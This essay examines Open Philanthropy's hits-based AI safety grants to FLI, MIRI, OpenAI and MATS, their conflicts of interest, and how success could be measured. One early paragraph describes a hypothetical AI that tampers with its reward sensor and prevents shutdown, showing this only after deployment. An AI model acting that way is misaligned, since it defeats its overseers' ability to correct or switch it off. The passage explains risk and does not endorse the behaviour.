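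The safer type is still worth supporting when this aversion is slightly stronger. Rethink Priorities considers a donor who needs at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before she will give up saving 10 for certain, though a 1% chance would have the same expected value as the certain option. Under one of the models, she shouldn't support either type. Rethink Priorities describes the models as work in progress, and the results depend heavily on guesses about how long the benefits last and how likely the projects are to backfire.

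Philosophers also disagree about whether to be risk-averse on other people's behalf. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) accepts that choices affecting others differ importantly from choices affecting oneself. He argues that when other people's welfare is at stake, donors should maximise expected welfare and reject risk aversion. Buchak, according to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, holds instead that morality requires a high degree of risk avoidance by default, especially in decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about climate change.

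Buchak's view favours work against extinction in the example where the catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen. But a long future could contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future, and a risk-averse theory gives extra weight to that possibility too. Richard Pettigrew shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that such theories sometimes imply that we should bring human extinction forward. Many readers will take this as proof that something in the argument is wrong, but Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude.

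## How was the new standard applied to AI grants?

In May 2016, a month after publishing the essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He made the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, using the funder's criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He called the decision a larger "bet" than the funder was making on any other cause. He meant a bet of senior staff time more than money, because staff time was scarcer and he knew of few AI projects ready for funding.

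### The case for the cause

Karnofsky was mainly concerned with transformative AI, which he defined as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He explained in a companion post that he wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". He estimated at least a 10% chance that somebody would develop transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He held that estimate with only "moderate robustness" and was more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

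Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse the technologies it made possible, or an AI system might cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. The AI company DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by rewarding it for higher scores. A much more capable system outside a game might learn that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward and preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might learn this only once people were using it in the real world, so earlier tests would have found nothing wrong. Karnofsky didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions.

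He argued that the stakes more than made up for the low probability. But to work out what a grant is worth, a donor also needs to know how likely a catastrophe is if transformative AI arrives, and how much of that danger the grant removes. Karnofsky gave no figure for either. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI and a 5% chance that it then kills all 8 billion people, and that a $1 million grant removes one part in 100,000 of the danger:

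0.1 × 0.05 × 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 400 deaths prevented

The same money spent on bed nets would prevent 200 deaths, at $5,000 per death prevented. If the AI grant removes only one millionth of the risk, it prevents 40 deaths, a fifth as many. A donor who also counts future generations will get much larger numbers for the AI grant, but those numbers still depend on the fraction of the risk it removes, which nobody can measure.

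Karnofsky considered the cause highly neglected. Only a few organisations worked on the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and their staff had little overlap with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk, the only private donor Karnofsky knew of on a similar scale, had turned his attention to OpenAI, an AI research nonprofit founded in 2015. But Karnofsky accepted that well-funded AI labs might eventually cover all the useful work.

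Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because transformative AI could be more than 100 years away and today's safety research might be irrelevant by then. He gave this objection less weight once he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. After talking to people about open technical problems, he also came to believe that researchers could usefully work on them now. Even if the research came to nothing, he thought the grants could help by getting more technically trained people to think about the risks. This is a sensible hedge, but it makes the programme harder to judge, because a funder can nearly always say that a failed project helped the field to grow.

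To test his views, staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and had 25 conversations. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed generally supportive. But most had spent little time on the subject, so their support is weak evidence, nearly as weak as their colleagues' silence had been. A few prominent researchers who staff thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk, and their objections could have been the most useful.

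Karnofsky also thought it would be easy to do harm. Publicity about the risks could lead to exaggerated press coverage and then to premature regulation, which he thought would be unhelpful or worse at that stage. It could also turn AI researchers against the subject. He worried that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber". His main precautions were to consult widely before making large grants and to give technical experts a central role.

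### A cautious start with the Future of Life Institute

Open Philanthropy had already tried relying on experts. In August 2015, it awarded the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Musk had given the institute $10 million after the conference in Puerto Rico, and the institute invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of that gift. Nearly 300 teams applied, and an expert panel chose the winners. Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had needed to choose the winners.

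Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, by then a technical adviser to the funder. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Open Philanthropy then considered what would happen without its money, much as GiveWell does for bed nets. Musk had capped his contribution and required the institute to spend it evenly over three years, so the institute couldn't use all of it if the panel picked any shorter projects. Staff therefore thought the competition was very unlikely to fund the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's money, though they expected some of those projects to find funding elsewhere.

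Staff did not estimate how much the projects would reduce the risk from AI. They wrote that the research might contribute nothing useful, which they saw as a problem with the whole field at that stage. They also disclosed a difficulty with the institute, which was both their partner in the competition and an organisation asking them for money. It had given them an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, but when they read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied.

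The panel funded 37 projects. According to Coefficient Giving's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of them had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. That works out at roughly $148,000 for each project the grant added. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole competition, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Staff thought the grant's effect on the field's growth was probably relatively small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

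Amodei may have made more difference than the money did. He sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those eventually won grants. Staff believed, but weren't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

Most of the judgments in this review came from Lempel, who had been the institute's main contact, and Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before Open Philanthropy hired him to lead its AI work. Both were assessing something they had worked on, but they had some criticisms. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth his time. Staff had also become more worried that some researchers would describe work they were already doing as AI safety to get a grant. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute four smaller grants for general support, totaling $550,000.

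### MIRI: a bad review and a growing grant

Open Philanthropy made a much greater effort to judge MIRI's research before giving MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 (the award date in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*). MIRI submitted five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, all from Agent Foundations, its theoretical research programme. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. The other was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

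The funder had four technical advisers on AI: Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Christiano and Dewey assessed the fifth result from a presentation, and Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research programme.

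The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the exception of one paper. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a serious objection because the chance of transformative AI that soon was Karnofsky's main reason for treating the cause as urgent.

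MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. Staff had no better way to assess it, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic. Staff therefore treated their own verdict as uncertain.

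Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. After the review, they thought a case could be made for anything from zero to that amount. They settled on $500,000 as the best way to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but didn't want to meet all its needs.

Some of the staff's reasons fit hits-based giving well. The reviewers might be wrong, other funders were unlikely to support such unusual research, and MIRI might do better with a new programme based on machine learning. Staff also wanted to reward MIRI for writing about the value alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, and to compensate it for the time it had spent on the review. These two reasons are about fairness to MIRI and don't depend on what the new money would achieve. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, the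 day Karnofsky published his change of mind, and said it was the largest grant MIRI had received.

Staff had said they would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI thoroughly after two, when they would need to see a stronger case. But in October 2017 they awarded $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which had been unpublished in 2016. Open Philanthropy had also made several more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

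Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left staff skeptical of the research, but staff were now more confident that it had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. A hits-based funder can reasonably act on one expert's enthusiasm, since it doesn't expect experts to agree about its best grants. However, a funder who asks enough people will usually find an enthusiast. If each of ten qualified reviewers has a 10% chance of loving a weak piece of work, the chance that at least one will love it is about 65%. The new review was a good reason to look at MIRI again, but less clearly a reason to give it two and a half times as much each year.

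Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $3 million in 2016, but its grants kept growing. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years, dated February 2019. A committee handled this grant, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, so new evidence about the research apparently played little part. MIRI received a further $7,703,750 in 2020. Including $150,000 for a retraining project, the grants totaled about $14.8 million.

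### OpenAI: $30 million and a seat on the board

In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in AI grants for 2016. About half of that, $5.56 million, was to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He didn't think he could point to any tangible impact yet. In an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said the funder had to rely on intermediate signs, such as more people doing AI safety research.

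In March 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, nearly three times the previous year's total. Under the agreement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and wrote that the case for the grant depended on it.

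Staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, a leading developer would have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. They found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so they preferred to be in a position to respond to whatever happened. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful analysis of future policy problems.

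This argument is hits-based, but it differs from the case for funding the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that would not otherwise have happened, whereas Open Philanthropy paid mainly to influence an organisation that other donors already supported. The value of the grant therefore depended on whether Karnofsky could change what OpenAI did.

Staff planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities or their own thinking. They admitted that their full reasons for the size of the grant would be too difficult to communicate. They had visited OpenAI and talked to its leaders, other AI labs, safety organisations and their own technical advisers. But they described nothing comparable to the formal outside review that MIRI had gone through for a grant one-sixtieth the size.

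Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's staff had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the two most suitable partners, based largely on the views of their technical advisers, some of whom worked at OpenAI.

Karnofsky had argued in 2016 for disclosing such ties instead of avoiding them, and the grant page does disclose them. Outsiders could therefore see the conflict of interest, but they couldn't tell whether someone with no ties to OpenAI would have made the same grant. Amodei and Christiano may have been right that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates, and few people were better placed to know. But their expertise and their interest in the decision came from the same job, so the two are hard to separate.

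### Was the seat too expensive?

The following month, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the seat cheap, since $30 million was only about 3% of the billion dollars that donors had promised OpenAI. Hoffman argued that the low price was the problem, because if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must be getting something else. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's public support for OpenAI's claim to be making AI safer. He worried that within a year or so, donors who saw the same funder backing OpenAI and the main safety groups would conclude that everyone who understood the risks approved of OpenAI.

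Commenters offered other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to offer him a board seat for free, but charged for it to make it easier to refuse others. It already had famous founders and plenty of talent, so it may not have needed anyone's approval. Donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might have been a large share of the cash OpenAI had.

Hoffman replied that several of these explanations contradicted Open Philanthropy's own account. He also thought the last one was a reason against the grant, because if $30 million was a lot to OpenAI, the money would help to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger from AI.

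Hoffman reasoned that either the money mattered and sped up OpenAI, or it didn't matter and OpenAI gained an endorsement. This reasoning is useful for finding hidden harms, but it doesn't show that they outweighed the benefits. The grant might have sped up OpenAI slightly, lent it some credibility and still been worthwhile if Karnofsky improved OpenAI's decisions enough. Hoffman was right that a funder can send a message through the size of a grant, as Open Philanthropy had acknowledged when it chose the amount for MIRI. But he offered little evidence that OpenAI wanted or needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

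### What followed at OpenAI

OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft the same year. Karnofsky stayed on the board, the role that the grant was meant to secure, until 2021. He had married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, and their relationship was one of the ties disclosed that year. By the time he stepped down, she had left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, with her brother and others, and he cited this as a potential conflict of interest.

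Helen Toner, who had earlier worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board that year. OpenAI had become a business in most respects, but as Vox explained, its nonprofit board could still change course if it thought the company had strayed from its mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. She no longer worked at Open Philanthropy, so she wasn't voting on its behalf. Still, the episode suggests that formal control over an AI company may give much less power than it appears to when the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

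Board discussions are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what Karnofsky achieved between 2017 and 2021. He may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety, but they might have done so without him.

The possible harm is just as hard to measure. Defenders of the grant say that OpenAI already existed and would probably have raised money from investors sooner if Open Philanthropy had refused. Critics answer that OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms and would have grown more slowly. The defenders seem right that the grant didn't create OpenAI, but that doesn't show how much the grant sped up its growth.

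In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the host asked Karnofsky whether he regretted the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he said OpenAI had also done a number of good things and set some important precedents. These points defend OpenAI's record better than they defend the grant, since OpenAI might have done the same good things without Open Philanthropy's money or Karnofsky on its board.

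Christiano, one of the two advisers named in the 2017 disclosure, left OpenAI for other work, including a period at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI Foundation has now appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. His appointment shows how often the same few experts serve as advisers, employees and overseers in this field, but it isn't evidence that the 2017 grant worked.

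### Conflicts of interest since then

Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing personal ties five months after it announced the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky's position remained awkward for some time after he left OpenAI's board, because he helped lead a major funder of AI safety work while his wife helped run an AI company that such work could affect. According to the Wikipedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, he took leave as co-chief executive in 2023 and returned as director of AI strategy. He left the funder in April 2024, spent time at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and joined Anthropic in January 2025, where he works on its responsible scaling policies, rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models.

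His move ended the conflict between his job as a funder and his family's interest in Anthropic. It also put the person who had done most to turn Open Philanthropy towards AI risk at a company developing advanced AI. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that such a company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He had made a similar case for the OpenAI grant, arguing that a leading developer is a good place from which to influence the rest of the industry.

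Coefficient Giving's financial interests became a more pressing question as it began to invest in companies as well as give grants. It makes "impact investments" in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies for the good they might do. On 22 October 2026 it announced a new standard practice of immediately donating any shares it receives from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity, and keeping no financial interest in the companies. It may choose other recipients in the future.

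The policy gives staff who recommend an investment less reason to hope, for the funder's sake, that the company becomes valuable. It doesn't address friendships, marriages or advisers who work for the company, which were the main conflicts in the OpenAI grant. It may not fully remove the financial interest, because Coefficient Giving also supports the Against Malaria Foundation through GiveWell. If the charity received $10 million in shares and Coefficient Giving then gave it $10 million less in cash, the funder would be as well off as if it had sold the shares itself. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Coefficient Giving plans to do this, but donors could check whether its cash grants for bed nets fall when the shares arrive.

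## Has hits-based giving produced hits in AI safety, and how could anyone tell?

For a grant to count as a hit, something very good has to happen, the grant has to help bring it about, and nobody else can have been ready to pay for the same work. These conditions are hard to meet even outside AI. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger lists the malaria vaccine R21 among the funder's biggest wins because the funder supported its late-stage trials. He adds in a footnote that Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works for the funder, deserves a lot more of the credit. R21 is plainly a large good outcome, but how much of it the grant achieved depends on who else would have paid for the trials, and how soon.

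With AI, nobody can observe the main outcome, which is a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Karnofsky gave a sense of the problem in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*. Open Philanthropy's staff had looked for a project that could absorb almost any amount of money and reduce the risk of extinction, so that they could compare other grants with it. They settled on technology for quickly developing vaccines and treatments in a pandemic, and guessed that it would cost about $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. Karnofsky stressed that this was only a guess. If it is right, a $250,000 grant does as well as the benchmark when it lowers the chance of extinction by:

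250,000 ÷ 245,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in a billion

Even $1 billion would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by only about four in a million. No observation could detect either change. Anyone looking for hits in AI safety therefore has to count intermediate results, such as new researchers or new safety methods, and argue separately that these make a catastrophe less likely.

### An attempt to count hits

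In December 2016, Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford, and later a co-founder of Rethink Priorities) offered $1,500 on the Effective Altruism Forum to anyone who could test hits-based giving against history. He worried that a funder with poor judgment would in effect give at random, so its grants would do about as much good as the average project in their field. That might be less good than bed nets do, even if the field's best projects were excellent.

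He suggested taking the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, adding up the good their biggest hits had done, and dividing it by all the money the foundations had spent. If the result was about as good as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households, he would be "pretty convinced". Dividing by total spending deals with survivorship bias because it includes the money spent on failures.

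By March 2017 a volunteer had taken on the project, and Wildeford had raised the payment to $2,000 and worked out a more careful plan. The volunteer would rank the 20 largest funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, by how far they relied on hits or on evidence. The volunteer would then look at the ten biggest grants from each of the five largest funders of each type, and select two that seemed likely to have had the most impact and two that seemed average. Wildeford and a colleague would rank the resulting 40 grants without knowing who had made them.

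That August he reported that the project wasn't feasible in this form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000. Even with better records, the plan would have missed a small grant that started something important, because it covered only each funder's largest grants.

Wildeford also thought people could compare Open Philanthropy's own grants with the Against Malaria Foundation after some years or decades, though he accepted that nobody might ever know the value of work on existential risk. His example of a possible hit was the campaign to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which had received 12.5% of the funder's grants outside GiveWell's charities. Berger now claims in his letter that the funder's work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, mostly through commitments from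 companies. That figure is the funder's own, but outsiders could start to check it by finding out whether the companies have kept their commitments.

### What could count against the method

A funder that expects nine in ten grants to fail can explain almost any failure, and can attribute even ten in a row to bad luck. Only a much longer run of failures would show that its expected 10% success rate was wrong. For AI grants, even a long run would be weaker evidence, because the grants can fail together.

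A funder can't test the 10% figure, however many grants it makes, if it chooses what counts as a hit afterwards. Suppose an AI grant could lead to a research result, a new researcher, a new organisation, a change in the law or more public attention, each with an independent 10% chance. The chance that a grant leads to at least one of these is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. A funder that made 50 such grants and named one outcome for each in advance would expect five hits. If it chose the outcomes afterwards, it could expect to report about 20, although the grants would have done the same amount of good.

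A funder could avoid this by writing down the outcome it is predicting, the deadline, the probability, what it thinks would happen without the grant, and who will judge the result. For a new training programme, it might give a 10% chance that within five years at least 50 graduates will hold research jobs they would not otherwise have found. This record still wouldn't show whether the research made AI safer, but it would make a wrong forecast visible.

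In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Nuño Sempere (2022) reported that Open Philanthropy's staff averaged about one forecast for every $1 million granted, and that the officers responsible for each cause both made and graded the forecasts. He thought the funder used them more to learn from past grants than to make the next decision. He proposed offering a prize for the best criticism before the funder put a lot of money into a new cause. He also wanted the funder to state a probability of success and let trusted advisers bet against it, though he admitted that the advisers would then profit from the funder's mistakes.

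Sempere suggested asking, among other questions, whether Open Philanthropy would regret a particular grant. This test would work well where the funder is likely to discover its errors. It would work less well for AI, because a funder and its advisers could share a mistaken view for decades without regretting the grant.

### The grant that became MATS

Berger claims in his letter that the funder "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards. This is a generous assessment of its own work, since MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already studying the risks, and Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute came before Open Philanthropy's first AI grant. More plausibly, Open Philanthropy helped a very small field grow by continuing to fund it when few others would. Open Philanthropy had been more restrained in its review of 2023, claiming a "(sometimes modest)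 role" in several of that year's developments, including greater awareness of the risks from AI.

Berger's main example from AI is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which trains people for careers in AI safety. He writes that the funder gave $250,000 in 2019 to the programme that would become MATS. It was then a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted to prepare software engineers for safety work over the summer. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures come from the funder and MATS. Berger discloses that his wife joined the staff of MATS in December 2025.

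This looks like the pattern hits-based giving predicts, in which a funder backs an unproven group early and the group grows enormously. But the 80% doesn't show how many people MATS added to the field. A programme that accepts fewer than one in ten applicants will mostly choose people who are already capable and keen. If 60 of every 100 scholars would have found similar work anyway, MATS added 20 people to the field, not 80. If employers had a fixed number of jobs, some of those 20 took a place from someone else. Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

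The $250,000 didn't pay for all of the growth either. MATS is now among the biggest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds training, events and student groups. Calculating the first grant's return from everything MATS has achieved would ignore the later funding and the work of its staff and mentors. The first grant may still have mattered most if the students would have given up without it, but Berger's account doesn't establish that they would have.

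Asya Bergal, who works on that team, collected testimonials in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told her that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He developed a research plan and found his first colleagues there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that any rule of thumb that would have kept people from working on MATS early on had turned out to be wrong. Hobbhahn's statement is direct evidence of counterfactual impact, and he was well placed to know. But Bergal says she partly cherry-picked the people she quoted, and Redwood receives grants from the funder whose judgment Shlegeris was praising.

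### What brought people into the field

Open Philanthropy also collected evidence more systematically by surveying about 200 people in 2020, most of whom worked on protecting the long-run future or were interested in doing so. Before the survey, its staff thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had influenced these people more than 100 times as much as the rest. The answers suggested that influence was spread substantially more evenly, though some efforts still had much more than others.

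This is awkward for an approach that expects most of its impact to come from a few huge successes. But the survey measured what had influenced people, not what they went on to achieve, so it doesn't refute the approach. If one of those people later makes a crucial discovery, whatever recruited them may turn out to have been a hit. The survey was also unlikely to find failures, because staff and their advisers invited people they considered promising. Those who had tried the work and left, or whom the community had put off entirely, were mostly missing.

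Bergal describes a second survey, in 2023, which asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without a list to prompt them, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 11% Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, but the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before the programme reached its present size.

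The 60% figure is impressive but probably overstates the funder's influence. Bergal acknowledges that the team found some respondents through organisations it was funding, and that people may have thought of those organisations because the funder was asking. Naming a student group also doesn't show that the group needed a grant. When Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard, there was no formal AI safety group, but seven to ten students already met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk.

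Some of the people Bergal quotes would probably have ended up in the field anyway. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would have entered AI governance regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. His colleague Catherine Brewer guesses that her friends at Oxford may have led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Six months is less than 2% of a 30-year career, but 10% of the time left if transformative AI is five years away, so the value of speeding people up depends heavily on when transformative AI is expected to arrive.

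For others the change was larger. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was heading for a career in finance and nearly accepted an offer from a trading firm. He says a call with 80,000 Hours was among the influences that persuaded him to try AI safety internships. A few cases like his are enough to justify funding some cheap advice sessions, provided the work people switch to is valuable.

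Readers of Bergal's post disputed that. One thought that most current alignment research was useless, as most work in any field is, and that people did more good by helping others understand the stakes. Another expected that perhaps half of those who started in the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. These are opinions, but the surveys can't show whether they're right, because they count people entering the field and don't measure how those people's work affects the risk.

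The same recruits might also speed up AI development. Critics raised this objection to the OpenAI grant, and it can extend to training programmes because Berger reports that MATS alumni are a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. Good safety researchers can make a company's products more reliable and improve its reputation, which helps it sell more and build faster. One reader told Bergal's critics that if recruitment now produced fewer employees for AI labs, that would be "a plus not a minus". It's hard to say how much the recruits speed up development, since that depends largely on whether the companies would have hired other people to do the same work.

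Bergal accepts that this kind of work can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to the public or giving power to the wrong people. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist convicted of fraud, as a substantial negative. She believes the benefits have outweighed the harms but doesn't explain her reasoning in detail, so her conclusion can't replace a count of both the benefits and the harms.

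### A slow start, then a billion dollars

The funder says it did not move fast enough, and Berger's letter refers to a "slow start" in technical AI safety, the research on making AI systems themselves behave safely. The funder gave $46 million for this work in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Berger explains that the field had previously lacked useful lines of research, but by early 2025 better AI models had made experiments easier, and the field mainly lacked money and people.

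This explanation is reasonable, but it is in tension with his claim that early bets compound. If the first researchers train the next ones, the field loses more from each year of delay than that year's grants. Berger also concedes that people who expected very capable AI to arrive soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives totals for a wider category, which adds security and field-building to technical safety:

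| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up.

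Coefficient Giving calls these sums only a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding. They indicate how strongly the funder believes in the cause, not whether its earlier grants worked. The new spending also looks rather different from the small bet on students that MATS represents. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, equals 640 grants of $250,000. A large grant to an experienced team may well be the better choice when time is short, but the success of MATS is little evidence of that. The funder is also looking for people to found new organisations, which is closer to what it did in 2019.

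The funder's growth also affects how many hits it can claim. In 2018 Karnofsky said it was very hesitant to provide more than half of any organisation's budget, so many of its successes had other backers who could claim part of the credit. A funder that spends $1 billion a year can more plausibly say that nobody else would have paid. But the more it spends, the less neglected the field becomes, and the next $1 million will probably achieve less than the first.

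### An audit outside AI

Sempere's review shows how an outsider can evaluate a programme whose results are easier to see than those of AI safety grants. Between 2013 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to US criminal justice reform. It had described the programme as largely a bet on Chloe Cockburn, the programme officer it hired. Early on, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that other causes had higher stakes or fewer funders, but thought a political "window of opportunity" could make up for this.

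Sempere modelled a campaign costing $2 billion to $20 billion, with a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the number of prisoners by 25% to 75%. He assumed that success would make this happen 5 to 50 years sooner. He valued each year of prison avoided at 0.2 to 6 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. At the upper figure, a year in prison is as bad as five years of ordinary life are good. He modelled the closure of Rikers Island, a New York jail, separately because it seemed an unusually good opportunity.

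| Project | Plausible range per QALY | Average cost ÷ average QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of the whole system | $1,300 to $290,000 | $8,160 |
| Closing Rikers | $200 to $19,000 | $837 |
| GiveDirectly | $160 to $2,700 | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $90 to $800 | $245 |

By these estimates, reforming the whole system costs about 33 times as much per QALY as bed nets do, and the two ranges don't overlap. Closing Rikers comes close to GiveDirectly in cost per QALY.

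Sempere first gave the average cost of systemic reform as $76,000 per QALY, and corrected it after readers objected. The mistake was to average the cost per QALY across possible outcomes, which would distort the evaluation of any hits-based programme. Suppose a $1,000 grant is equally likely to produce 1 QALY or 100. The cost per QALY is then either $1,000 or $10, which average $505. But the grant produces 50.5 QALYs on average, so the expected cost is about $20 per QALY. The bad outcome accounts for almost all of the $505, so an auditor who used this method would reject nearly every long shot.

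Even after the correction, the review evaluates a hypothetical campaign 10 to 100 times as large as the real one. It doesn't count the people who left prison because of Open Philanthropy's grants. Sempere also left reoffending and the savings to taxpayers out of his main model, and he said his unfamiliarity with the research was a major weakness. His estimates are useful evidence that bed nets looked like the better choice in advance, but much weaker evidence of what the grants achieved.

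The funder's own figures supported the same conclusion. In 2020 Cockburn put the programme at about a quarter of the value of GiveWell's top charities, after "a lot of hedging and assumptions and guessing", though she personally thought the true figure was higher. The programme also had an explicit, checkable standard. It valued a year of prison averted at $50,000 and aimed for at least a hundredfold return, so a $1 million grant had to avert at least 2,000 years of imprisonment, before discounts for uncertainty and shared credit. The political window could also be checked, and one reader of the review recalled that Congress took until the end of 2018 to pass a limited compromise bill.

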